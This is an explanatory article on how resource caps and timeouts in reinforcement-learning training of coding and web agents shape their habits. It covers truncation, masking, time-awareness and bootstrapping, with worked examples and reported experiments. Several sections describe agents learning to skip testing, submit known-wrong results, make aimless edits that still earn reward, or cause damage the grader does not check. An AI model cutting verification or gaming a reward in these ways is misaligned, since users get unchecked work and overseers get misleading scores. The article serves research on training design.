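# How resource limits and timeouts shape what AI agents learn to do

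## What limits an agent works under

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a command line or a web search, reads the results and picks its next action. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actions that led to a high score more likely. Each attempt is called a run (also a rollout, trajectory or episode). The harness, the software around the model, limits how long a run lasts, how much text the model writes and how much computing power it uses.

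These caps determine which runs count as successes, and the agent learns from its successes. An agent with generous limits can run the tests twice and back up a file before editing it, but under tight limits it may score higher by skipping both.

### One run of a coding agent

*Sandman* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for training agents, describes a typical coding run. The agent receives a copy of a software project and an issue (a written bug report), for example that a date parser crashes on 29 February. It runs commands and edits files in a sandbox, an isolated environment. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and grades the result by running tests.

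The sandbox limits how much processing power and memory an agent can use. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on training data for agents, each run had one virtual processor and 2,048 MB each of memory and storage. A run that exhausted its memory scored zero.

Models write in tokens, which are chunks of text a little shorter than a word. Most setups cap the tokens in a single turn, which is one output of the agent together with the result it gets back. These caps vary widely. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, allowed 32,768 tokens per turn. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, sets the cap at 1,024, including reasoning.

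Next the agent runs the project's tests to reproduce the crash, but a timeout on single commands can stop them before they finish. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which trains agents for document and spreadsheet work, stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. *ThunderSync* allows 120 seconds. A test suite that takes four minutes won't finish under either limit, so the agent has to split it up, run only a few tests or skip them all.

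Every command and result goes into the context window, the text the model can read at once. Mehta and Chen's coding agent had a window of 258,048 tokens. In *ThunderSync* the window holds 131,072 tokens, and the run ends when it is full because the harness never deletes old turns. The harness does shorten long outputs to their first 2,048 and last 2,048 tokens, but printing one big log file still uses 4,096 tokens that the agent might need later.

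The harness counts the agent's turns, including those spent on mistakes. In both *ThunderSync* and *Muted Distillation*, a badly formatted command uses up a turn and returns an error message. Some harnesses also cap tool calls, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe. Where the agent can make only one call per turn, the cap on turns limits tool calls too.

Agents can also work under a wall-clock limit. Mehta and Chen gave a coding run five hours, while *OpenThoughts-Agent* gave 1,800 seconds and set no cap on turns. Unlike a token count, the clock keeps running while the agent waits for a slow test or a busy model server, so the same sequence of actions can finish in time on one day and run out of time on another.

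An agent's spending can also be limited. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents on finite element analysis, a way of simulating physical systems. One harness had a limit of 75 US dollars per task, along with limits of 2 million tokens, 7,200 seconds and 200 steps. No run reached the 75-dollar limit.

When an agent works under several limits, only the one it reaches first matters. *ThunderSync* permits 300 turns of 1,024 tokens each, or 307,200 tokens in total, but it also caps the whole run at 16,384 generated tokens. An agent that uses every token in each turn reaches that cap after 16 turns. To use all 300, it would have to average about 55 tokens per turn, including reasoning.

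### From reward to update

The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. Training changes those probabilities. The grader turns the outcome of a run into a number, the reward, which is usually coarse for coding tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, with no reward for intermediate steps.

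A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may be easy. So the trainer has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the runs. The average reward of the group is the baseline, and a run's advantage is its reward minus that average. For a group of four:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄) / 4

The update then pushes up the probability of every token the agent wrote in a run with a positive advantage, and pushes down every token in a run with a negative one. The bigger the advantage, the harder the push. Golubev and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards; Mehta and Chen don't. (An older approach trains a second network, a critic, to predict the expected reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline.)

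Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained coding agents mostly with groups of four and a cap of 60 turns. Here is an invented group under that cap, on the leap-day bug, assuming that unsubmitted work scores zero:

| Run | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixes the parser, runs the tests, submits at turn 45 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | Edits the wrong function, submits at turn 30 | 0 | −0.5 |
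| C | Fixes the parser, is still running tests at turn 60 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | Fixes the parser, submits at turn 25 without testing | 1 | +0.5 |

The update treats runs B and C the same, although C had a working fix. It makes everything in C less likely, including the correct edit and the tests. If the cap were 70 turns and C submitted at turn 64, the rewards would be 1, 0, 1 and 1, the average would be 0.75, and C's advantage would be +0.25. Training would then make C's first 60 turns more likely, even though they were the same as before.

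If all four runs fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Mehta and Chen drop such groups. These groups are common. In Tang and colleagues' baseline, which used groups of eight and a fixed harness, all eight runs failed in 50.9% of groups. A tighter cap would presumably raise that share, and tasks that need long runs would be the first to drop out of training.

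### Termination and truncation

A run terminates when the agent finishes, gives up or reaches a true end state. In Golubev and colleagues' setup, the agent ends the run with a "submit" command. A run is truncated when a limit cuts it off, as happened with run C. *Rufus-Air* lists endings of both kinds. A final response with no further tool calls is termination, while an exhausted budget or a full context window is truncation. The list also includes runtime errors, which don't fit either category very well because the fault may lie with the infrastructure. Tang and colleagues count a submission on the last allowed turn as complete, so a single turn can separate termination from truncation.

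Termination and truncation are kept apart because a zero after termination means the agent's answer was wrong, while a zero after truncation means it had not answered yet. The grader cannot determine whether it would have. Golubev and colleagues found that overlong runs often came from an agent stuck in a loop. Other overlong runs, like run C, are slow but correct.

Trainers also differ in how they treat unfinished work. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a timeout scored zero. The harness in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, runs the agent up to a turn limit and then extracts the patch for testing. An agent that runs out of turns can apparently still succeed if its edits already work, so Run C would have earned a 1 under that harness. A trainer can also leave truncated runs out of the update, which is called masking.

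### Three ways to impose a budget

A harness can cut a run off without telling the agent that a limit exists. Training can then teach the agent mostly an average pace, because it reinforces whatever habits tended to fit under the cap, on short and long tasks alike. One observation from Tang and colleagues fits this, though it falls well short of proof. Their baseline agent ran tests 2.87 times per run at the start of the first pass through the tasks and 1.58 times at the start of the second. They trained each configuration once and do not claim to know what caused the drop.

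A harness can also show the agent its budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent must answer the same question about millions of records within 10 hours and 5 million tokens. The agent can check its remaining time and tokens at any point. The harness ends the run when either runs out and scores whatever answers are in the output file. An agent that can see how much remains can, in principle, use more on a hard task and still leave enough for checking. Tang and colleagues applied this idea in training, with a harness that gave the agent reminders to reserve turns for checking and submission. However, the agent may learn to wrap up whenever it sees the reminder, even if the work is unfinished.

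The last option is to penalise use. Golubev and colleagues reduce the reward by an amount that grows with every turn past a threshold. Unlike a cut-off, this penalty affects runs that finish in time. If two successful runs both pass the threshold, the longer one earns a lower reward, so training favours the shorter one even if neither came close to being cut off.

Developers can combine these limits. In Mehta and Chen's training on office-style tool use, the agent had a cap of 200 turns and three hours, received a notice to wrap up as its context filled, and was penalized for very long turns.

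### Two published settings

NVIDIA's public training guide *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* limits each agent to 200 turns, 3,600 seconds and sequences of 196,608 tokens in the software-engineering stage of Nemotron 3 Super's training. An agent that used every turn would have an average of 18 seconds per turn to generate text and run commands. On a project with slow tests, an agent will probably run out of time well before it runs out of turns. Each update uses 32 runs on each of 16 tasks, or 512 in total, and up to 768 agents work at once. The cluster has 512 GPUs, half of which generate the agents' text.

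Tang and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, with 8 GPUs and a model of 9 billion parameters. In training, a run could last 60 turns and fill 65,536 tokens of context. In evaluation, it could last 150 turns and fill 131,072. They say they kept training runs shorter to limit the resources used, since each update needs several runs per task. In evaluation the agent makes only one attempt per task, so they could leave it room "to read, verify, and submit". They also cite earlier work in which shorter runs made reinforcement learning more stable.

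The average training run in their baseline lasted 52.19 turns, against a cap of 60, and used 32,212 tokens, about half the context. Turns were therefore the tighter limit, and a great many runs must have ended at or near the cap. An agent trained this way is never rewarded for anything it does after turn 60, so it gets no practice at using the 90 extra turns it has at evaluation.

Limits can differ even more between training and testing. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* describes runs of up to 100 alternating model calls and commands in training and up to 500 on benchmarks. *ThunderSync*, however, uses the same limits for both.

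### Why have limits at all

The obvious reason for the lower turn limit is to reduce computation. Most of Tang and colleagues' configurations needed 184 training runs for each of 46 updates. With a limit of 60 turns per run, each update takes at most 11,040 turns. With a limit of 150, it would take up to 27,600.

An agent that gets stuck repeating the same failing command will keep using tokens until someone stops it or something breaks.

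A slow run also leaves other hardware idle. Many setups now train asynchronously, updating the model on finished groups while other runs continue. That helps, but *Sandman* points out that a run waiting for its sandbox still occupies a slot that another run could use. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model on several kinds of task and wanted a fixed share of each kind in every update, so the slowest kind could hold up all the others. They gave slow tasks more parallel slots, which eases the problem without shortening any run. NVIDIA moved software engineering into its own training stage for much the same reason.

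The remaining reason for limits is containment. The sandboxes in *Nemotron 3 Super* shared memory and an operating-system kernel with the machine they ran on. A runaway process could use up the whole machine's memory, and an agent that typed "killall" to clean up after itself could shut down the training job. NVIDIA added a filter that blocks dangerous commands and replies with safer alternatives. It also added a watchdog that kills processes when memory use passes a limit but leaves the agent's terminal session alive, so the agent can recover and continue the run. *LEGO-RL* (2026), another training system for coding agents, puts processor and memory limits on each run's sandbox to contain excessive resource use.

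## How a time limit makes rushing pay

An agent can learn to hurry even when its time limit exists only to save computation. Reinforcement-learning researchers studied this problem before language-model agents became common, mostly with simulated robots and small grid puzzles. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) is a good place to start.

Pardo and colleagues distinguish between time-limited and time-unlimited tasks, a distinction that a lot of training software ignores. A time-limited task has a deadline built in. An agent bidding in an auction that closes at noon gets nothing for a better bid at 12:01, so how it should act depends on how close noon is. A time-unlimited task has no deadline of its own, but the trainer stops runs early for convenience. For example, a trainer might restart a walking robot every thousand steps to give it more varied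 experience, even though the robot should eventually walk for as long as anyone wants.

Most caps on coding agents are like the one on the walking robot. Someone who needs a broken date parser fixed cares about cost and waiting, but the fix doesn't suddenly lose its value to them at turn 60.

### When the agent can't see the time left

Under a real deadline, the value of a situation, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there on, depends on the time left. Suppose a coding agent has a working fix that it hasn't submitted, and unsubmitted work scores 0. The value is nearly 1 with 20 turns left and 0 with none left. An agent that can't see the remaining time can't tell these situations apart, a problem that Pardo and colleagues call state-aliasing, so it learns an average value that is wrong for both.

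Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap where the agent loses 1 point on every later step. The run ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last one. An agent without a clock can't carry out that plan, so the best it can do is never jump.

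The Two-Goal Gridworld shows how the wrong averages arise. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. Reaching the top-right cell gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left cell gives 20. Each move subtracts 1, and standing still subtracts nothing. If the agent starts too far from both goals to reach either in time, its best choice is to stand still.

Pardo and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for every action in every cell and moves each estimate towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next cell, multiplied by a discount factor γ (here 0.99). Using an estimate in place of the rewards that actually follow is known as bootstrapping. The standard agent doesn't bootstrap when time runs out, because it treats a timeout like any other ending. But since it can't see the clock, the same cell sometimes leads onward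 and sometimes ends the run for no visible reason. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, the estimate settles at:

v(s) = 2/3 × (−1 + γ × best neighbouring value) + 1/3 × (−1)

A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. The formula gives about 31 for a cell two moves from the goal, 20 at three moves and 12 at four. With only three steps left, the agent can't reach the goal from four moves away, so the true value of that cell is 0. Because the formula values it at 12, the agent sets off anyway and loses reward with each move. The trained agent did always head for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

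The remedy is time-awareness, which means adding the remaining time to the agent's input. With T as the limit, t as the current step, r as the reward just received and s′ as the next state, the target y becomes:

- y = r, if the run ends for any reason, including the limit
- y = r + γ v(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

The time-aware agent learned to walk to the nearest goal when it had time and to stand still when it didn't.

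A visible clock doesn't always make an agent more cautious, though. In another task, Queue of Cars, a car starts nine slots from an exit, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching it. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the run. If the car stays where it is the remaining 10% of the time, overtaking all the way succeeds about 35% of the time. Queuing always reaches the exit eventually, but takes 18 steps on average. The time-aware agent learned to choose between queuing and overtaking based on the distance and time left. Agents that couldn't see the clock learned a fixed mix of the two for each position, and that mix varied with the random seed.

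An agent is right to take more risks as a real deadline approaches, as long as its reward reflects everything that can go wrong. The same policy would be reckless if a collision did damage beyond ending the run.

Pardo and colleagues also tested time-awareness on 19 standard robot-control tasks, using PPO, a common training algorithm with a critic. Time-awareness significantly improved performance and stability. On several tasks, the standard agent at first performed as well as the time-aware one but then stopped improving. As it got better at staying upright, it reached the time limit more often, and the unexplained endings disrupted its critic's value estimates more. With no discounting (γ = 1), the standard agent's training often collapsed.

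The time-aware agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, learned to throw the robot ahead just before the 300-step limit. This gains some distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the run had continued. An agent that can see its deadline has no incentive to leave things in a good state afterwards.

Language-model agents can partly track how much time they have left. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never changes, an agent only needs to know the elapsed time, which it can measure itself. A model with its whole history in context could count its turns and learn that turn 55 is late when every run ends at 60. It can't do this if the cap varies from run to run, or if the limit is in seconds and the harness doesn't show the elapsed time.

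### Bootstrapping when the limit is only for convenience

If the task has no real deadline, the agent shouldn't learn about the limit at all. Here the trainer should continue to bootstrap at a timeout, as though the run were going on:

- y = r, if the run reaches a true end state
- y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at the limit

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. It fills in an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cutoff. Run C in the leap-day example scored 0 because the cap ended it while the agent was testing a working fix. If a critic estimated a 90% chance of success from that point, this method would credit the run with 0.9 (ignoring discounting).

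With this change, the gridworld agent still trained on three-step runs but learned to head for the 50-point goal, which is the right policy when time is unlimited. On Hopper, the robot trained on runs of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while tests lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

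Bootstrapping is hard to apply to language-model agents. It needs a critic, which training with a group baseline doesn't have, and it works only if the critic's predictions are reliable. A hopping robot looks much the same at step 200 as at step 20, so its critic has often been trained on what happens next. A coding agent stopped at turn 60 has 60 turns of history, and no training run continues past that point, so its critic would have to extrapolate from shorter histories.

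### A careful policy and a quick one

Suppose an agent can work in two ways (the numbers are invented). The careful policy succeeds in 90% of the runs it finishes and needs 40 turns on average. The quick policy succeeds in 70% and needs 25. Run lengths follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 10 turns for the careful policy and 5 for the quick one. A truncated run scores zero. Then

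expected reward = success rate × Φ((cap − mean length) / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point, which here is the share of runs that finish in time.

| Cap on turns | Careful runs that finish | Expected reward, careful | Expected reward, quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 84% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 69% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
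| 30 | 16% | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The two policies earn the same at a cap of about 48 turns. Below that, the quick policy earns more, even at a cap of 45, which is longer than the average careful run.

Training follows the difference between the two columns. Say the agent works carefully with probability q, and training adjusts a single number θ that sets q through a logistic curve. The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is then

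q(1 − q) × (careful reward − quick reward)

At a cap of 50, careful runs earn 0.06 more reward on average than quick ones, so training makes the agent more careful. At a cap of 45, careful runs earn 0.08 less, so training makes the agent quicker until hardly any careful runs are left. The average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.70, which would look like progress on a chart, but the success rate of finished work falls from 90% to 70%.

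A cap also favors speed within the careful policy. With a cap of 45 turns, the careful runs that finish average about 35 turns, while those that hit the cap would have averaged about 51 without it. If this difference comes partly from how much the agent checks, training favors runs with less checking, even if the agent has never tried the quick policy.

An agent may also cause damage that the grader doesn't check for, such as deleting a file that no test uses. This doesn't change any number in the table, because the reward has no term for the damage. If it happens in 0.5% of careful runs and 5% of quick ones, training at a cap of 45 increases damaging runs from 5 to 50 per thousand, and the reward still goes up.

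Detecting the damage wouldn't be enough either, unless the penalty were large. At a cap of 45, the careful policy wins only if the penalty d for a damaging run satisfies 0.62 − 0.005d > 0.70 − 0.05d, so d must be above about 1.8, which is more than the reward for a success.

Time-awareness would help a lot in this example. If a careful agent could tell that it was nearing the cap of 45, it could submit what it had, with the quick policy's 70% chance of success. Its expected reward would then be 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 0.31, or about 0.84. That is well above the quick policy's expected reward, and the agent would still check its work properly in most runs.

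Long runs often fail in practice, but the example assumes that a run's length is unrelated to its chance of success. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* reports that failed runs in its baseline training averaged 34,988 tokens and successful ones 24,592. Some of that gap exists because runs that hit the cap usually count as failures. But where long runs would have failed even without a cap, the cap disadvantages the careful policy less than the table suggests.

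### Discounting as a soft limit

A trainer can create the same pressure without a cap by discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for every turn before it arrives, so a success after n turns counts as γⁿ. If we use mean lengths, the careful policy earns 0.9 × γ⁴⁰ and the quick one 0.7 × γ²⁵. These are equal when γ¹⁵ = 0.7/0.9, or γ is about 0.983. The careful policy earns more than the quick one at γ = 0.99 (0.60 to 0.54) but less at γ = 0.98 (0.40 to 0.42).

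Discounting is equivalent to a constant chance of being cut off. If rewards keep their full size but the run ends after each turn with probability 1 − γ and scores zero, the chance of surviving n turns is γⁿ, so the expected reward is the same as with discounting. At the break-even value, the chance of a cut-off is about 1.7% per turn, and a run that never finished by itself would last about 60 turns on average.

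A hard cap of 60 turns, by contrast, leaves the careful policy well ahead, at 0.88 to 0.70. Under that cap, an extra check does no harm as long as the run still finishes in time. The random cut-off is harsher because it can come at turn 10 as easily as at turn 60, so every extra check raises the risk that the run ends before the task is done.

Trainers may still have a reason to discount heavily. Pardo and colleagues point out that a lower γ reduces the confusion from hidden time limits, because rewards beyond the limit count for less. But it also puts more pressure on the agent to hurry. The group-baseline formula from the previous section has no discount factor and gives every turn in a run the same advantage, so agents trained with it face only the hard limit.

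### Short runs reach the trainer first

In asynchronous training, where updates don't wait for every run, short runs can have too much influence even without a time limit because they finish first.

Suppose a trainer launches equal numbers of careful and quick runs at the same time, using the lengths from the example. After 30 turns, 84% of the quick runs and 16% of the careful ones have finished. If the trainer takes runs in the order they finish, its first updates will be based mostly on quick runs.

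*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, describes a bias at startup, when long runs have not yet had time to finish. This bias could lead the model to learn a false link between length and reward. The remedy is to generate several times as many runs as one update needs before making the first update, so that long runs can finish. The trainer then considers length when it picks from the stored runs.

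The bias should fade after training has run for a while, because careful runs then finish at the same rate as they start. But staleness can bring it back. The model changes during a long run, and trainers often discard runs that began under a version that is too old, so long runs are the most likely to be discarded. The Solar trainer drops only the outdated tokens and keeps the rest of the run.

Some trainers build in this bias permanently by starting more runs than they need and dropping the unfinished ones once enough are complete. *DORA* (2026), a paper on an asynchronous training system, objects that this skews the sample towards short runs and distorts the group baseline. If a trainer starts four careful and four quick runs and keeps the first four to finish, it may well keep only quick ones. It then compares quick runs only with each other, so the comparison can't show that the careful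 policy succeeds more often.

The AgentCPM Team (2026), in *AgentCPM-Explore*, saw a similar risk when training a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Very short successes enter the updates sooner and could make the model overfit to simple patterns. They also tend to come from tasks the model can already do. The team therefore excluded successful runs below a minimum length, and discarded very long failures because the mistake could be anywhere in them. Both rules weaken the push towards short runs. Performance fell when the team removed both rules together, so the effect of excluding short successes alone is unclear.

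### When the extra turns are waste

An agent can speed up without cutting corners if it drops wasted turns. A pass/fail reward gives the same 1 to a 20-turn repair and to a 70-turn repair that reads the same file five times. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-TRACE* that this leaves room for "trajectory inflation", in which the agent learns to take turns it doesn't need.

They tested whether shorter examples make better training material. For each step of a demonstration, a stronger model proposed several actions, and a checking program picked the one that made the most progress for the fewest tokens. A second pass removed steps that made no difference to the result, including repeated tests with no real edit in between. Han and colleagues then trained models to imitate either the original demonstrations or the shortened ones. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark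 of 500 real software issues:

| Model size | Demonstrations | Issues resolved | Average steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 33.6% | 74 | 33.0 million |
| 4 billion | Shortened | 37.8% | 66 | 25.9 million |
| 30 billion | Original | 56.4% | 77 | 37.2 million |
| 30 billion | Shortened | 59.2% | 69 | 26.3 million |

Both models became faster and better. But the checking program had access to the hidden tests and to the part of the code that needed repair, so it could distinguish wasted steps from useful ones. A turn limit removes whatever steps come last, useful or not, and in a coding run the last steps are often testing.

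Search agents also sometimes waste turns by continuing to search after they have enough evidence to answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, worried that their training method could push agents towards "excessive verification". When a correct run was longer than average, they went back to a point just before the end and let the agent try again. If it reached the right answer in fewer steps, they treated the extra step as redundant and masked it. Without this masking, the average F1 score, a measure of how closely answers match the reference, fell from 54.6 to 53.7.

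That gain is small, and the test for redundancy can flag useful steps. A check that catches a mistake once in 20 runs will look redundant in most of the other 19. But masking is fairly mild, because it withholds credit from the step without punishing it.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that runs grew longer over training when the reward came from a verifier and shorter when it came from a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. So a pass/fail reward doesn't automatically produce haste. Something else has to make long runs score lower, such as a cap that many of them hit.

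The length of an agent's runs alone can't show whether it has become skilled or careless. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, hints that nearly gave away the answer cut the tokens per training run by 40.8%. Tested without the hints, the model trained with them averaged 32.7% across three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for the baseline. Hints that explained only the general idea behind a repair cut tokens by 14.5%, and the model trained with those hints averaged 38.3%.

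### What happens when researchers vary the limit

Few experiments train the same agent under different limits, and none of those described below also measures how often the agent checks its work. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained web-browsing agents based on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B.

Shen and colleagues first compared training caps of 5, 10 and 20 steps on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that mostly take around six steps. The agent with a cap of 5 learned quickly, then got worse with further training. In testing, it often stopped too early, even though every agent could use up to 30 steps. The researchers suggest that it had too little data, because a short cap produces fewer successful runs, and those runs are shorter. The agent with a cap of 20 learned slowly. At first it treated going back and clicking random links as rewarding,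 because those actions appeared in some successful runs.

The training used only successful runs, so it never penalized a run for hitting the cap. The agent with the tightest cap still learned to stop early. Leaving truncated runs out of the update doesn't remove the bias, because the remaining successes are all short enough to fit under the limit.

A larger experiment compared fixed caps of 10 and 30 steps with a cap that rose from 10 to 30 during training. The table gives success rates on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites.

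| Cap in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With a cap of 10 steps, the agent used fewer steps as training went on, and the share of actions in which it went back or started a new search also fell throughout. With the rising cap, both began to increase once the agent was allowed more steps. This is the best evidence that a training cap changes how an agent works as well as how long it takes. However, going back helps an agent recover from a wrong turn, which isn't the same as checking an answer.

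A higher cap didn't guarantee good work. The agent with a fixed cap of 30 began exploring aimlessly, and on WebVoyager it ended up performing worse than the untrained model. Even the agent with the rising cap could be careless at the end. When asked for a code repository from 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that the date was wrong and submitted it anyway.

A tight cap can also suit the task. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared search agents that had 4 turns in both training and testing with agents that had 32. Three of the four training methods scored about 5% higher with 4 turns. The questions almost never needed more than eight searches, so the extra turns were of little use, and they made training less stable.

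Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested a related limit on the length of training demonstrations. Their agents learned command-line tasks by imitating a stronger model's runs, which the researchers cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Agents trained on the shortest demonstrations tended to stop too soon. Successful attempts rose from 78 at 4,000 tokens to 111 at 12,000, then stayed level at 110 at 16,000. Successes in which the agent hit a failure, diagnosed it and recovered rose from 61 to 82. At 16,000 tokens, successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction instead of 10.8, with almost no further gain in recoveries.

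The agents trained on short demonstrations learned without reward or punishment, but they saw less of the late part of a run, when agents tend to recover from mistakes and check their work. A cap in reinforcement learning probably also reduces how much agents see of this stage, while the reward adds its own pressure.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* did count checks, but it kept its cap fixed at 60 turns. The previous section described how the baseline agent tested less in the second pass than in the first. The same drop appeared in two other versions of the training. Tests per run fell from 3.16 to 1.78 in one and from 2.83 to 1.21 in the other, even though the agent in the latter had a testing tool and reminders to check its work. This drop would be expected from the arithmetic of the careful and quick policies under a tight cap, but it would also appear if the agent had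 become better at writing correct patches and needed fewer tests. Training the same agent again with a cap of 150 turns would help separate the two explanations.

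## What training does with runs that hit the limit

Run C in the leap-day example had a working fix when the 60-turn cap ended it, and the trainer scored it zero. The trainer could instead have left the run out of the update, or graded the patch as it stood. Either choice also changes what the agent learns from runs A, B and D, because all four share a baseline. Here is the same group under five different rules:

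| What the trainer does with run C | Group average | Advantage of A and D | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it zero | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Masks it and drops it from the average | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | none |
| Masks it but counts it as zero in the average | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | none |
| Grades its patch, with full credit | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
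| Grades its patch, with half credit | 0.63 | +0.38 | −0.63 | −0.13 |

Developers have tried all of these rules except full credit on purpose, and they disagree about which ones work.

### Scoring the run zero

The simplest rule is to score these runs zero, which creates the pressure to rush, and that rushing can backfire. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to repair defects in scientific simulation code. In one training attempt, they scored every truncated run zero. The average reward rose at first, then collapsed to below its starting point, while the number of tokens the agent wrote per turn fell by more than two-thirds. As the turns got shorter, more runs used up their allotted turns before finishing the repair, which produced more zeros and pushed the agent to shorten its turns further.

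The trainer made this worse by giving each token equal weight when it averaged the update, so a run of 30,000 tokens counted ten times as much as a run of 3,000. The truncated runs were often the longest, and Geng and colleagues point out that those are often attempts at the hardest repairs.

A coding agent can also develop the opposite habit and check its work for so long that it never submits. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *SWE-Master*, early in reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter model. The agent kept writing tests, revising them and changing its code. Limits cut off about 20% of its runs, which received no reward. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

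Song and colleagues then graded the patches left by the truncated runs and found that about 24.3% solved the issue. So roughly 5% of all runs had produced correct repairs that the trainer counted as failures. The researchers attribute these cases to the agent's underconfidence and to tests it had made so strict that its own correct patch failed them.

The agent should have submitted its fix in these correct but unsubmitted runs, but a zero for the whole run doesn't separate that mistake from the correct work. The other three-quarters of the truncated runs had no working fix, so a rule that treats every truncated run as successful would usually be wrong.

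### Masking the run

Masking avoids the unfair penalty by ignoring the run. The best-known example is *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent that Together AI built with the Agentica research team. Its developers adapted the idea for agents from DAPO, a training method that masks responses that fill the context window. Their "compact filtering" masked any run that filled its context, reached the maximum number of steps or spent more than 20 minutes generating.

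The agent started from Qwen3-32B, an open model, and learned by reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 updates. Together AI also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without compact filtering and reports that it prevents or delays a collapse in reward.

The developers' main reason for the filter was to prevent undeserved rewards, rather than to avoid unfairness to slow runs. An agent may write a correct patch in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit random files until it runs out of time. If the patch still passes the tests, a trainer that grades unsubmitted work will reinforce the aimless edits too. With masking, the agent can earn a reward only if it decides to submit, which should encourage it to test its work first. During training, the agent took more steps and wrote less in each one, so it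 at least spread its effort over more interactions with the code.

Song and colleagues tried the same masking rule on their agent and got the opposite result, with reward falling continuously until training collapsed. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the agents' prior training and tasks. Together AI's agent had no prior training on demonstrations and worked on relatively simple tasks. Song and colleagues' agent had already learned to imitate about 60,000 long runs by stronger models, and its tasks were more varied and difficult.

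Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but some of Together AI's failed experiments fit it. The developers tried reinforcement learning on four models that had first imitated runs by Claude, and none improved after 100 iterations. Training on two other sets of tasks, where all the attempts at a task often failed, brought only limited gains. Because these experiments don't isolate masking, they show only that the recipe as a whole was sensitive to its starting point and its data.

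The two projects also compared masking with different alternatives. Together AI argues against giving full credit for unsubmitted patches, while Song and colleagues compared masking with half credit. Both could be right if masking is better than full credit but worse than half credit. That still wouldn't explain why training with masking collapsed in one project and not in the other.

### What masking optimises

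*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that masking can go wrong in PPO, the training algorithm with a critic, even when the measured reward looks healthy. A trainer can mask a truncated run by leaving it out of the policy's update, the critic's update or both. The paper shows that leaving it out of both changes the goal of training.

Take a single task s. Let π(τ) be the probability that the agent produces run τ, let R be that run's reward, and let C be the set of runs that finish before the limit. The chance of finishing is

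P(C) = Σ π(τ), summed over runs in C

A critic that only ever sees finished runs learns to predict their average reward:

V = E[R | s, C] = Σ π(τ) R / P(C), summed over runs in C

Now ask how this average changes as training adjusts the policy. By the quotient rule, its gradient is

∇E[R | s, C] = Σ ∇π(τ) R / P(C) − V × ∇P(C) / P(C)

Since ∇P(C) is the sum of ∇π(τ) over the same runs, the two parts combine. Writing ∇π(τ) as π(τ) ∇log π(τ) then gives

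∇E[R | s, C] = E[(R − V) ∇log π(τ) | s, C]

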